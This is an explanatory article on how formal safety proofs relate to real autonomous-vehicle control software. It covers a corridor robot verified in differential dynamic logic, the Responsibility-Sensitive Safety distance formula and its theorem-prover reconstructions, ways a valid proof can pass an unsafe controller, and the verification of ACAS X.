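# From mathematical safety proofs to verified control software for autonomous vehicles

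## What a safety proof says and what a working vehicle needs besides

Control software decides, many times a second, how hard an automated vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers. A safety proof for such a vehicle shows mathematically that, under stated assumptions, every behaviour of a model avoids a set of unsafe states, chiefly collisions. Such proofs belong to formal methods. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) defines these as mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. A proof covers every state the model admits, of which there are infinitely many for a moving vehicle, while a road test or simulation covers only the situations someone thought to run.

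The proof, however, is about a set of equations, and a program controls the vehicle. The program works with rounded numbers and with measurements that are slightly old and slightly wrong, and the processor takes time over each step. Even if the formula for a safe distance is correct, the program can misapply it, for example by taking the distance in feet and the speed in metres per second.

### A robot in a corridor

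One small example is enough to explain nearly all the vocabulary. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a toolchain that turns proved models into machine code, describes a robot that drives straight down a corridor towards a wall. Its distance to the wall is d, its speed is v and its top speed is V. The controller, the program that chooses the speed, runs repeatedly, with at most ε seconds between runs. If d ≥ εV, the controller may choose any speed between 0 and V. It may also stop the robot at any distance by setting v to 0.

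The plant is the physical part of the system as the model describes it. Here it amounts to two differential equations: d′ = −v (the distance shrinks at the speed of travel) and t′ = 1 (a clock runs). The controller resets the clock at every run, and the model lets the motion continue only while t ≤ ε. Because the controller acts in steps and the plant moves continuously, the two together form a hybrid system. Bohrer and colleagues write it in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems, and prove it safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The whole claim fits on a line:

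`d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0`

The part before the arrow lists the starting conditions: the robot has not already gone through the wall, and neither the top speed nor the delay is negative. The star stands for any number of rounds, each made up of control and then motion, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The final d ≥ 0 is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do.

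The rule deliberately leaves the choice of speed open. It describes a control envelope, a set of permitted actions that the proof covers as a whole. An engineer can use a smooth controller or a jerky one without a new proof about the motion, as long as the controller stays inside the envelope. Safe-distance formulas for cars, such as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, follow the same idea but add reaction time and braking.

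The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the loop, d ≥ 0 is itself an invariant. Suppose it holds when the controller runs. If the controller stops the robot, d does not change. If it drives the robot, the test has just established that d ≥ εV, and the robot then moves at V or slower for at most ε seconds, so it covers at most εV. Either way, d ≥ 0 still holds at the next run, and the same argument applies to every run after that.

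To cover the moments between runs, the proof uses a stronger condition, d ≥ v(ε − t), which means that the remaining distance is at least as far as the robot can travel before the controller next runs. When the clock t is 0, this follows from the test, or from v = 0 if the robot has stopped. As the robot moves, both sides decrease at the same rate, v, so the condition stays true. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so d is never negative either.

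For the hobby robot the team used, V was 25 cm per second and ε was 220 milliseconds, so εV is 5.5 cm. If the robot were exactly 5.5 cm from the wall and moving toward it at full speed, it would touch the wall just as the controller ran again. The specification allows this because d = 0 counts as safe.

### What the proof took for granted

The argument is airtight for the symbols. The robot on the floor is another matter, and Bohrer and colleagues measured several of the differences.

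The proof assumes exact distances. The robot's laser sensor is off by up to 3 cm either way and detects about 94 percent of obstacles. If it reports 5.5 cm when the wall is 2.5 cm away, the test passes, and at full speed the robot hits the wall a tenth of a second later, before the controller runs again.

The proof assumes that each cycle of sensing, deciding and acting takes no longer than ε. Cycles took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance through a Python driver, and the team set ε to 220 milliseconds. In a 300-millisecond cycle, the robot would travel 7.5 cm, which is more than the 5.5 cm allowed for.

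The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. The team included this margin in the sensed distance. That is reasonable for a machine that drives slowly relative to its braking power, but a car at motorway speed needs a model that includes braking.

The processor also does arithmetic on words of fixed length, whereas the logic uses real numbers. If the product εV grows too large for its word, it can wrap round to a negative number and make a test pass when it should fail.

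The equation d′ = −v also holds only if the wall stays still, because it makes the robot's own speed the only thing that can change the distance. When Bohrer and colleagues simulated a malicious obstacle that moved toward the robot, the run no longer fit the model, so the theorem no longer applied, whatever the controller chose.

The people who built it already knew this. Their follow-up paper, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), calls the corridor robot a toy example because it leaves out curved motion, acceleration and disturbances in the actuators (the motors and brakes that carry out commands). The paper's richer model includes all three, but the paper warns that some guarantees no longer hold when sensors or actuators have bugs or when a planner supplies an unsafe route.

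*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which applies to a model, from an operational guarantee, which applies to a real system in its surroundings. The real system has a property if the model has it and the assumptions behind the guarantee are true of that particular system. A proof establishes only the first condition. Somebody has to establish the second by other means, and it helps if the assumptions are written down, which they often are not. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on control, verification and run-time checking, and tagged each by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8 percent of the tags, and sensing and perception together for 8.5 percent. The share for sensing and perception is probably low because, as they suggest, many analyses assume good sensing without saying so.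 Explicit timing assumptions were also scarce, though the survey left out real-time scheduling research, where they are probably more common.

### The links from requirement to road

To build an autonomous vehicle, developers turn what people want into equations, the equations into a control rule, and the rule into code, which they then run on hardware on a street. Something can go wrong at each step.

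| Link | Question | How the corridor robot could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Does the written requirement cover what people expect of the vehicle? | The robot never moves. It satisfies d ≥ 0 for ever and is useless. |
| Model | Do the equations allow for every motion that matters? | The "wall" is a door, and it opens towards the robot. |
| Control rule | Does every action that the rule permits keep the model out of unsafe states? | The designer writes d ≥ 0 as the test for driving, in place of d ≥ εV. |
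| Source code | Does the program do only what the rule permits? | The program tests the previous distance reading. |
| Machine code | Do the processor's instructions do what the source program means? | A compiler bug sends the motor command out before the test. |
| Processor and timing | Does the hardware carry out the instructions correctly and in time? | Another task holds the processor for half a second. |
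| Sensors and actuators | Do readings and motor responses stay within the errors that the model allows? | The laser beam passes through a glass panel. |
| Vehicle in traffic | Do all the assumptions hold together where the vehicle drives, and go on holding? | The owner of the building polishes the floor, and the robot slides. |

The corridor proof answers the third question and no other.

Mathematics helps least with the requirement, even though it looks like the easy link. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into 2,895 robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo had issued a software recall in December 2025 and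 said its fix was fully in place by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents came after that date, while Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a school district's letter about a car that went by while a student was still in the road.

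The drives in that filing all met the standard "never hit anything". Waymo said that a software issue contributed, so the fault may lie in the code or in perception, and the company's written requirements may have covered school buses adequately. But a team that had proved only freedom from collision would have had no failed proof to reveal the problem.

A proof about source code or machine code ordinarily assumes that a stored value stays as the program left it, but physical effects such as radiation can change that value. In 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command while the autopilot was engaged, injuring several people on board. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, identifies the mechanism as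 a single event upset, in which radiation disturbs a chip and corrupts data in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons.

### Verified, validated, certified

Engineers distinguish between "verified", "validated" and "certified", though everyday speech does not. Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, while validating it means showing that the specification was the right one. A system is certified when an authority has accepted it on the basis of evidence.

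NASA's systems engineering handbook frames verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" The terms have not always been used this way. Course slides from UC Irvine present similar questions alongside the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions, in which validation means checking finished software against its requirements. NASA's sense of validation is wider and covers whether the product does what the customer intended, in the environment where the customer will use it. The wider sense is better for vehicles because the requirements themselves may be wrong.

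NIST's *Certification*, an entry in a lexicon from the US standards institute, defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specific requirements. NASA describes an audit in which the certifying authority receives the whole body of evidence. Neither definition requires a mathematical proof, so a certifier can approve a vehicle on other evidence. A controller with a flawless proof may also never come before a certifier. NASA distinguishes verification, which engineers carry out once for a design, from acceptance checks on each unit as it leaves the factory. A safety proof applies to the design, so it cannot rule out a crookedly mounted sensor on an individual robot.

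For the corridor robot, validation means asking whether d ≥ 0 is the right requirement. It is not enough on its own, since a robot that never moves would satisfy it. In their 2019 paper, Bohrer and colleagues therefore also prove liveness, which means that the robot can always still reach its next waypoint. Adding liveness improves the specification, but no theorem shows that it is complete.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that the requirements are complete, or that the model is. People recognise bad behaviour more readily than they can state the rule against it. Anyone who tries to prove that a model omits nothing important must first describe the world, which produces another model. They allow exceptions where intent and environment have firm bounds, which a street lacks. For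 example, an engineer can state exactly that an 8-bit adder must return the right sum for every pair of inputs, but even then timing, power consumption and heat tolerance each need a further requirement.

The corridor proof leaves even verification unfinished, although that is where a proof should be strongest. Bohrer and colleagues ran two controllers on their robot. Controller A keeps to a set speed while that is safe and otherwise stops. Controller B does the same until it nears the obstacle, then jumps to full speed. The proved model was the same for both, but B violates it, and a separate run-time check had to stop the robot. The theorem concerns the rule, so someone must still establish that a given program obeys it.

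Some proofs cover the program itself. Krentsel and colleagues point to the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and say that a sound proof of this kind closes what they call the evaluation gap, the possibility that a checker accepts a program that breaks its requirements in some situation the model includes. For a vehicle, closing the gap takes a refinement proof, which shows that the abstract rule allows everything the concrete program can do once it is compiled and runs with finite arithmetic.

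## A safe-distance formula and the decisions it leaves open

The corridor proof works because the wall stands still and the robot stops almost at once. On a road, the obstacle is usually another car, which can brake at any moment, and the car behind it needs time and distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) addressed this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), states five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule gives a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in a lane.

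### Deriving the gap

Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane, and neither reverses. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before braking gently.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | response time: the longest the rear car takes to start braking | 1 s |
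| a | the rear car's strongest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | gentle braking: the least deceleration the rear car then keeps up | 4 m/s² |
| B | hard braking: the strongest deceleration the front car may use | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², which is 25 + 1 = 26 m, and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ = 27 m/s. Then it brakes. A car that slows evenly from speed v at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it covers v²/(2b). Here that is 27²/8 = 91.1 m, and the rear car comes to rest 117.1 m from where it began. The front car stops within v_f²/(2B) = 25²/16 = 39.1 m. The gap at the start has to make up the difference, about 78 m:

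`d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))`

The latest version of the RSS paper gives the same formula with different symbols, and Hasuo (2022) derives the same expression in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The gap runs from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, so a program that uses the distance between the cars' centres overstates the gap by about a car's length.

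Comparing stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B, which means the cars cannot touch earlier and then separate. If the rear car starts faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks throughout. If it starts slower, the gap may grow until the speeds match, and after that it only shrinks. Either way, the gap is smallest at the start or at the end. Hasuo calls the assumption that b is less than B crucial, and a developer could break it by accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If b exceeded B, two cars could collide while both were still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point was behind the front car's.

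Induction extends the argument from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey, as it did for the corridor robot. While the gap is at least d_min, the rear car may drive in any way within its limits. Before any collision, there must be a first moment when the gap falls below d_min. From that moment, the rear car has ρ seconds to start braking at b or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The calculation above covers exactly this manoeuvre.

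The result depends heavily on the parameters. With both cars still at 25 m/s, changing one value at a time gives these gaps:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1 m |
| Response time 0.5 s | 58.2 m |
| Response time 0 | 39.1 m |
| Gentle braking at 6 m/s² | 47.7 m |
| Hard braking at 10 m/s² | 85.9 m |
| Front car stops dead | 117.1 m |

Halving the response time shortens the required gap by nearly 20 m. But half of the original gap would remain even if the rear car responded instantly, because the formula allows for the front car braking twice as hard as the rear car.

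### What RSS guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide driving into sensing, planning and acting, and their theorem is about planning. They prove that a car that follows the rules will not cause an accident, provided it senses its surroundings correctly. It can still be in an accident that others cause. A car boxed in on a multi-lane motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. They also prove that no collisions occur if everyone on the road follows the rules.

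They treat sensing separately, with a target of at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. They propose three independently built subsystems, based on different sensor technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability at most p and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the majority errs with probability at most 6cp², where c measures how much their errors tend to occur together. For p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, that is 6 in 10 billion. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on c. The paper argues from how sensors work that the errors are nearly independent (bad weather affects cameras more than radar, for instance), but a developer would have to measure c.

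The authors give acting much less attention because they consider it "by and large well understood by control theory". They also set aside hardware faults and software bugs, which they assign to functional safety, the engineering discipline concerned with failures in electronic systems. They study what they call nominal safety: whether the car's decisions are safe when hardware and software work without error. The RSS guarantee therefore does not cover a bug in the code that computes d_min.

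### What a programmer still has to decide

Whoever uses the formula has to choose all four parameters, ρ, a, b and B. B is especially hard to set because the rear car's software cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake. If the software assumes 8 m/s² and keeps a gap of 78.1 m, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that does no more than the formula requires will hit the stationary front car at about 8 m/s. The right values also change with road conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different settings for wet roads, ice and snow, so some part of the software has to recognise those conditions.

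When there are more than two cars, RSS handles them in pairs. The program calculates the limit each neighbour places on its own car's acceleration and obeys the strictest one. This works only because RSS doesn't require a car to speed up for a tailgater. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front at the same time. The pairwise limits can also conflict where routes cross, so RSS adds priority rules to prevent this.

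To apply the formula on curved roads, the programmer needs a description of the lane's shape, which has to come from a map or the cameras. The RSS paper straightens the road mathematically by measuring forward position along the lane's centre line and sideways position in lane widths. This method assumes that the centre line consists of straight pieces and circular arcs, and that the lane is no wider than half the radius of any bend. For car parks, which have no lanes, the paper uses a different rule that compares whole sets of possible paths.

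The formula also assumes that the brakes reach their full rate the instant the response time ends. If braking built up evenly to 4 m/s² over half a second, the rear car in the example would need another 6.7 m. A programmer can allow for this buildup by lengthening ρ, but only if they know that the formula leaves it out.

The hardest case to program may be a gap that is already too short. On its website, Mobileye says that the car brakes as soon as the distance falls below d_min, and keeps braking until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. The paper's rule is more complicated, because the response depends on how the danger arose. When two cars drive side by side, their distance along the road is already unsafe, and only the sideways distance protects them. If one drifts towards the other, the basic response is for the drifting car to stop drifting, and the other car need not brake. If the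 drifting car does not respond, the other car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. To find a suitable manoeuvre, it predicts that the drifting car will keep its current acceleration.

A program that follows the paper therefore has to store which distance became unsafe last. It has no such record when a car that is already too close first appears from behind a lorry. For hidden road users, the paper relies on assumptions about how fast they can reasonably be moving. A competent programmer working from the website would write different software from one working from the paper.

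### Putting RSS into theorem provers

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argued that RSS gives equations of motion but does not formalise its rules in logic, so nobody can reason about the rules or derive their consequences. Researchers using theorem provers have since supplied much of what was missing for the distance rules.

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the RSS proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step, and found that parts of it did not hold. In their reconstruction, the proof relies on the claim that if the front car is ahead at the start and end of a short interval, and both cars brake throughout, they have not collided in between. They show position curves that meet these conditions and still cross during the interval. They also object that the original does not separate the response time, which is a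 property of the car's design, from the interval between two observations of the traffic. A proof ought to hold for any sufficiently short interval between observations.

The theorem still holds, but their replacement proof, about 700 lines long, uses the invariant that the gap always exceeds v_r²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), the difference between the two braking distances with no allowance for response time. For two cars at 25 m/s, this is 39.1 m. Between 39.1 and 78.1 m, the rear car may no longer accelerate but can still stop in time if it brakes at once. Below 39.1 m, braking at b no longer guarantees that it will avoid a collision.

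Extending the proof to any number of cars in a lane was easy, as the RSS paper said it would be, and took about 100 more lines. Sideways movement was much harder than the paper suggested. A car too close to the one in front can simply stop, but sideways speeds can point either way, and the proof needed 64 cases. All of these proofs assume perfect sensors, cars that stay in their lanes and drivers who follow the same strategy.

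Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used in the corridor example. As in that example, their model is a loop of control and motion. When the gap is safe, the cars may choose any acceleration within their limits, and when it is not, they must carry out the proper response. They proved the model safe for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. They also proved that the formula gives the smallest safe distance, which the original paper had not done. If the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision.

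Crisafulli and colleagues proved that a shorter distance is safe for a car that gives up its freedom to accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Their variant, RSS+, replaces a, the strongest acceleration the car could choose, with the acceleration it actually chooses. In the worked example, a car that holds a steady speed through the response time needs 64.1 m instead of 78.1 m. This is compatible with the theorem that the longer distance is the minimum, because that theorem covers a car that remains free to accelerate.

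Strauss and Mitsch took from the envelope a concrete rule for driving at a safe distance. Under this rule, the rear car always accelerates as hard as it is allowed to, and the front car always brakes as hard as it is allowed to. They proved by refinement that the rule stays within what the model permits. They then defined a translation into Python and proved that the translated program reaches only states that its source could reach. The proof treats Python's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, so it does not cover rounding errors. In simulation, they ran a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have braked. A monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step, early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash that followed.

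The formula printed in their paper has ½·a where the RSS paper has ½·a·ρ². The two agree at a response time of 1 second, so a programmer who copied the printed formula and tested it only on the 78 m example would not notice the error. At 2 seconds, the printed formula gives a distance 3 m too short. The safety theorem would be false with that formula for any response time above 1 second, so the error is probably in the text and not in the model that KeYmaera X checked.

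Avoiding collisions does not get a car to its destination, as the motionless corridor robot showed. An extension called goal-aware RSS also covers reaching the goal. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its logic, dFHL. A dFHL statement means that if condition P holds at the start, program α will finish, condition Q will hold at the end, and safety condition S will hold throughout. The main example is a car that must pull over and stop at a given spot on the hard shoulder. According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), the ordinary collision rules are necessary here but not sufficient. The method splits the manoeuvre into stages, such as single lane changes, and works backwards from the final stop to find what must be true before each stage begins.

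The drawback is that each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, as *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) points out when it applies the logic to junctions. Using RSS broadly would therefore require a great many proofs.

### A library and two standards

Intel released an open-source C++ library for RSS, which is described in a paper on Mobileye's list of RSS publications. The library checks the car against each object around it and returns limits on acceleration. Developers who use it don't have to code the formula themselves, but they still have to supply the parameters and an accurate list of objects.

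Mobileye also points to two standards. The China ITS Industry Alliance approved one, numbered 0116-2019, that takes its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. The engineering association IEEE published the other, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, but it prescribes no formula and leaves developers to choose the values and defend their choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to settle those values, because they amount to what one driver may expect of another.

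Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues call it influential in their survey, *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. They also report work that encodes RSS's assumptions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, so that standard tools can test whether a vehicle complies.

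### Caution, parameters and blame

One complaint about RSS is that it makes cars too cautious. In the worked example, 78 m at 25 m/s is a following time of 3.1 seconds, well above the two seconds that drivers commonly learn. When discussing a stopped vehicle hidden behind the car in front, the RSS paper rejects a rule that would require 45 m at 30 m/s, because ordinary motorway drivers keep much less. Yet the example parameters require 78 m at a lower speed.

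Faster reactions shorten the safe distance enough to answer much of the complaint. Crisafulli and colleagues calculated distances at 110 km/h with stronger braking (5.8 m/s² for the rear car and 11 m/s² for the front). With a human response time of 1 second, the formula gives 90 m, and RSS+ gives 69 m for a car at steady speed. With the 0.03 seconds they assume for an automated system, the distances fall to 40 m and 39 m, both below the 61 m of the two-second rule. A response time of 0.03 seconds is optimistic if it has to include sensing and the build-up of braking; the corridor robot needed about 0.2 seconds per cycle. Crisafulli and colleagues also criticise the abrupt switch between free driving and compulsory braking, which can make a car brake and accelerate in quick succession. RSS+ smooths the switch by letting the car reduce its acceleration before it has to brake.

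The formula can also require too small a gap. Suppose a car doing 25 m/s pulls in just ahead of one doing 10 m/s. With the example parameters, the faster car needs 39 m to stop and the slower one 29 m, so d_min is zero and any gap counts as safe. This is correct as long as the faster car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If it hits something and stops dead, the required gap leaves the car behind no room to stop.

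Mobileye responds to criticism of the parameters by saying that they represent an unavoidable trade-off. If B were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as a stationary wall, and traffic could not flow. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a formula without assumptions, but it gives developers no basis for choosing a value, and the proof holds for reckless values as well as sensible ones.

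A deeper objection is that RSS replaces avoiding harm with assigning blame. Hasuo lists assigning liability among its first applications and sees this as a benefit to manufacturers, who currently face unclear legal risks. In one of the RSS paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, so the authors conclude that it may approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". A careful human driver, however, would slow down on seeing a small child at the kerb.

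The authors respond with the fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault if it can do so without causing another. On its website, Mobileye calls avoiding the crash the car's utmost priority, even if that means crossing a lane line. The rule partly answers the objection, but it gives a weaker guarantee than the distance formula. It applies once the situation is already dangerous, requires action only if a suitable manoeuvre exists, and relies on a simple prediction of what the other party will do.

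The authors also accept that there may be no clear responsibility for some collisions. In another of the paper's examples, a car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle, and the car behind runs into it despite having kept its proper distance. The driver who swerved had come too close to the stationary vehicle but took no part in the collision.

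## How a valid proof can pass an unsafe controller

With badly chosen parameters, RSS yields a theorem that is true but describes cars unlike the ones on the road. A less visible error occurs when a model's conditions exclude the situations in which the controller would fail. A theorem prover then correctly accepts the safety proof, because every step follows, but the vehicle can still crash in those situations.

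### Proofs about a robot that never brakes

Suppose the corridor robot's controller always drives at full speed, written `v := V`. The robot will hit the wall, yet each formula below is true and has a valid proof. `start` stands for the earlier starting conditions (d, V and ε are not negative), and `move` means that the clock resets and the robot travels for at most ε seconds.

In the crudest case, the assumptions contradict each other:

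`start ∧ d ≥ 10 ∧ d ≤ 5 → [(v := V; move)*] d ≥ 0`

One engineer assumes that the robot starts at least 10 m from the wall, and another assumes that the wall is within the sensor's 5 m range. No distance satisfies both assumptions. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a safety formula with both assumptions in its "if" part is true for any controller and any requirement.

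A model can also lose the dangerous runs along the way:

`start → [(?d ≥ εV; v := V; move)*] d ≥ 0`

The question mark denotes a test. A run that fails it ends there and no longer counts, because the square brackets cover only runs that pass all their tests. In the original model, the controller could always stop the robot instead, but here the designer has forgotten that option. Once the robot is within 5.5 cm of the wall, the model contains no further motion, so no run reaches the wall. A real motor, however, would keep turning at its last setting. The omission even shortens the proof by one case.

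*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot: `?x = 0; x := 1`, where nothing else in the program uses the variable x. Inside a loop, the first round sets x to 1, so the test fails in the second round and every run ends, which means a safety proof for that loop covers only one round of driving.

The equations of motion can hide a crash in the same way:

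`start → [(v := V; t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ d ≥ 0})*] d ≥ 0`

The conditions after the `&` must hold throughout the motion. Someone has added d ≥ 0 because a robot cannot pass through a wall. This condition makes motion in the model end at the wall, so the requirement holds whatever the controller does.

In the last example, the robot's own driving forces an assumption about its surroundings to come true:

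`start → [(d := *; ?d ≥ εV; v := V; move)*] d ≥ 0`

The command `d := *` gives the distance any value, like a fresh sensor reading, and the test keeps only values of at least εV. The designer reasonably meant that walls do not appear right in front of the robot. But the model applies the condition in every round, after the robot has moved. If the robot starts 6 cm from the wall and drives 5.5 cm, it has 0.5 cm left. The model then drops the run in which the wall stays put and keeps only those in which the wall has jumped back.

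### A car that accelerates towards an obstacle

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows that errors like these can allow a faulty driving controller to be proved safe in KeYmaera X. In the paper's example, a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle in its lane. In each round, the perception software reports the obstacle's position c, and an ordinary driving program requests an acceleration. A safety controller either passes the request on or replaces it with full braking, and the car then moves for at most T seconds. The driving program is a black box, so the proof is meant to show that the safety controller alone keeps the car's position x from exceeding c.

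No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The model therefore assumes that whenever perception reports an obstacle, the car has room to stop: c − x ≥ v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its ordinary braking rate. The safety controller passes a request on if

`c − x ≥ vT + ½·A·T²`

where A is the strongest acceleration that the driving program may request. This checks that the car cannot reach the obstacle before the next round, but not that it can still stop afterwards.

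In the paper's numerical example, the car is stopped 1 m from the obstacle, with T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². The right-hand side of the test is exactly 1 m, so the test passes. The driving program requests 1.8 m/s². After one second, the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s, 0.1 m from the obstacle. Braking at 3 m/s², it would need 0.54 m to stop. Stopping in 0.1 m would require braking at 16 m/s², twice the hard braking in the RSS example.

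On a road, the car hits the obstacle. In the model, the next round starts with the assumption that the car has room to stop, which rules out every run in which the obstacle hasn't moved at least 0.44 m further away. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this model safe with the invariant x ≤ c. They call the controller "exploiting" because its acceleration forces the obstacle to move.

The second model keeps the same faulty test and adds a design requirement that the driving program never request an acceleration that would carry the car further in one round than its braking distance. Perception already guarantees that much room, so the car cannot reach the obstacle whatever the safety controller does. The proof succeeds even with the safety controller deleted. As printed, the requirement also prevents the car from ever moving. The model starts the car at rest, where its braking distance is zero,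 so the driving program may not request any forward acceleration.

Selvaraj and colleagues add two obligations to an ordinary invariant proof.

One proof obligation concerning the surroundings is that, in every state the invariant allows, the model must permit the obstacle to stay where it is or move further away. The invariant x ≤ c fails this obligation because it allows the state with 0.1 m to go, in which the model does not permit the obstacle to stay where it is. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x) allows only states from which the car can stop before the obstacle. It meets the obligation, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof correctly fails.

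The other obligation is to show that at least one round breaks the invariant when the safety controller is removed. Otherwise the proof establishes nothing about that controller.

| Model | Ordinary proof | With the extra obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that forces the obstacle to move | succeeds | fails: the weak invariant lets the obstacle be forced away, and the controller breaks the stronger one |
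| Controller that is never needed | succeeds | fails: the invariant holds without the controller |
| Corrected controller | succeeds | succeeds with the stronger invariant |

The corrected test adds the distance needed to stop after the round, (v + AT)²/(2b). The result is the RSS distance to a stationary obstacle, with T as the response time. In the numerical example, this distance is 1.67 m, so the car stays where it is.

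The extra obligations have limits. Someone has to specify which behaviours the surroundings must remain free to show, and the paper's list doesn't include an obstacle that rolls towards the car. The obligation about the controller is met if the controller matters in just one round, so a controller that the model hardly ever tests can still pass. The problem also occurs outside this logic. Software that generates controllers automatically from a specification can produce one that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the car is safe" by making the assumptions false. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a study of that field which found no complete solution.

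### ACAS X: comparing a proof with half a trillion table entries

The fault in the car can be found with a few lines of algebra. ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, is a much harder case because its decisions come from tables that a computer optimised without regard to proof. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or keep vertical speed within a limit. Its purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The optimisation penalised near mid-air collisions heavily and each alert slightly, since pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. The tables are therefore designed to give up some safety in exchange for fewer nuisance alerts.

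In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out where each piece of advice is safe, independently of the system's tables, and proved that result. They then looked up what the tables advise in the same situations, rather than trying to prove the tables safe.

When the advice is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, for example, the pilot in the model responds within a set delay and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The weakest compliant response produces a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other compliant path lies on or above it. In the intruder's frame of reference, a box 1,000 ft wide and 200 ft high slides along this lowest path. If the intruder starts below or to the side of every position of the box, no near collision can follow. Those starting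 points form the safe region for the advice.

The team wrote each region in two forms. The first is the condition that the intruder is outside the box at every future time t, which suits a proof in a theorem prover. The second is a list of inequalities without "every", which a computer can evaluate quickly. Proving the two forms equivalent took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), whose method generates the second form automatically. Transferring the safety theorem from one form to the other originally took more than 200 proof steps, which Prebet and Platzer cut to 16.

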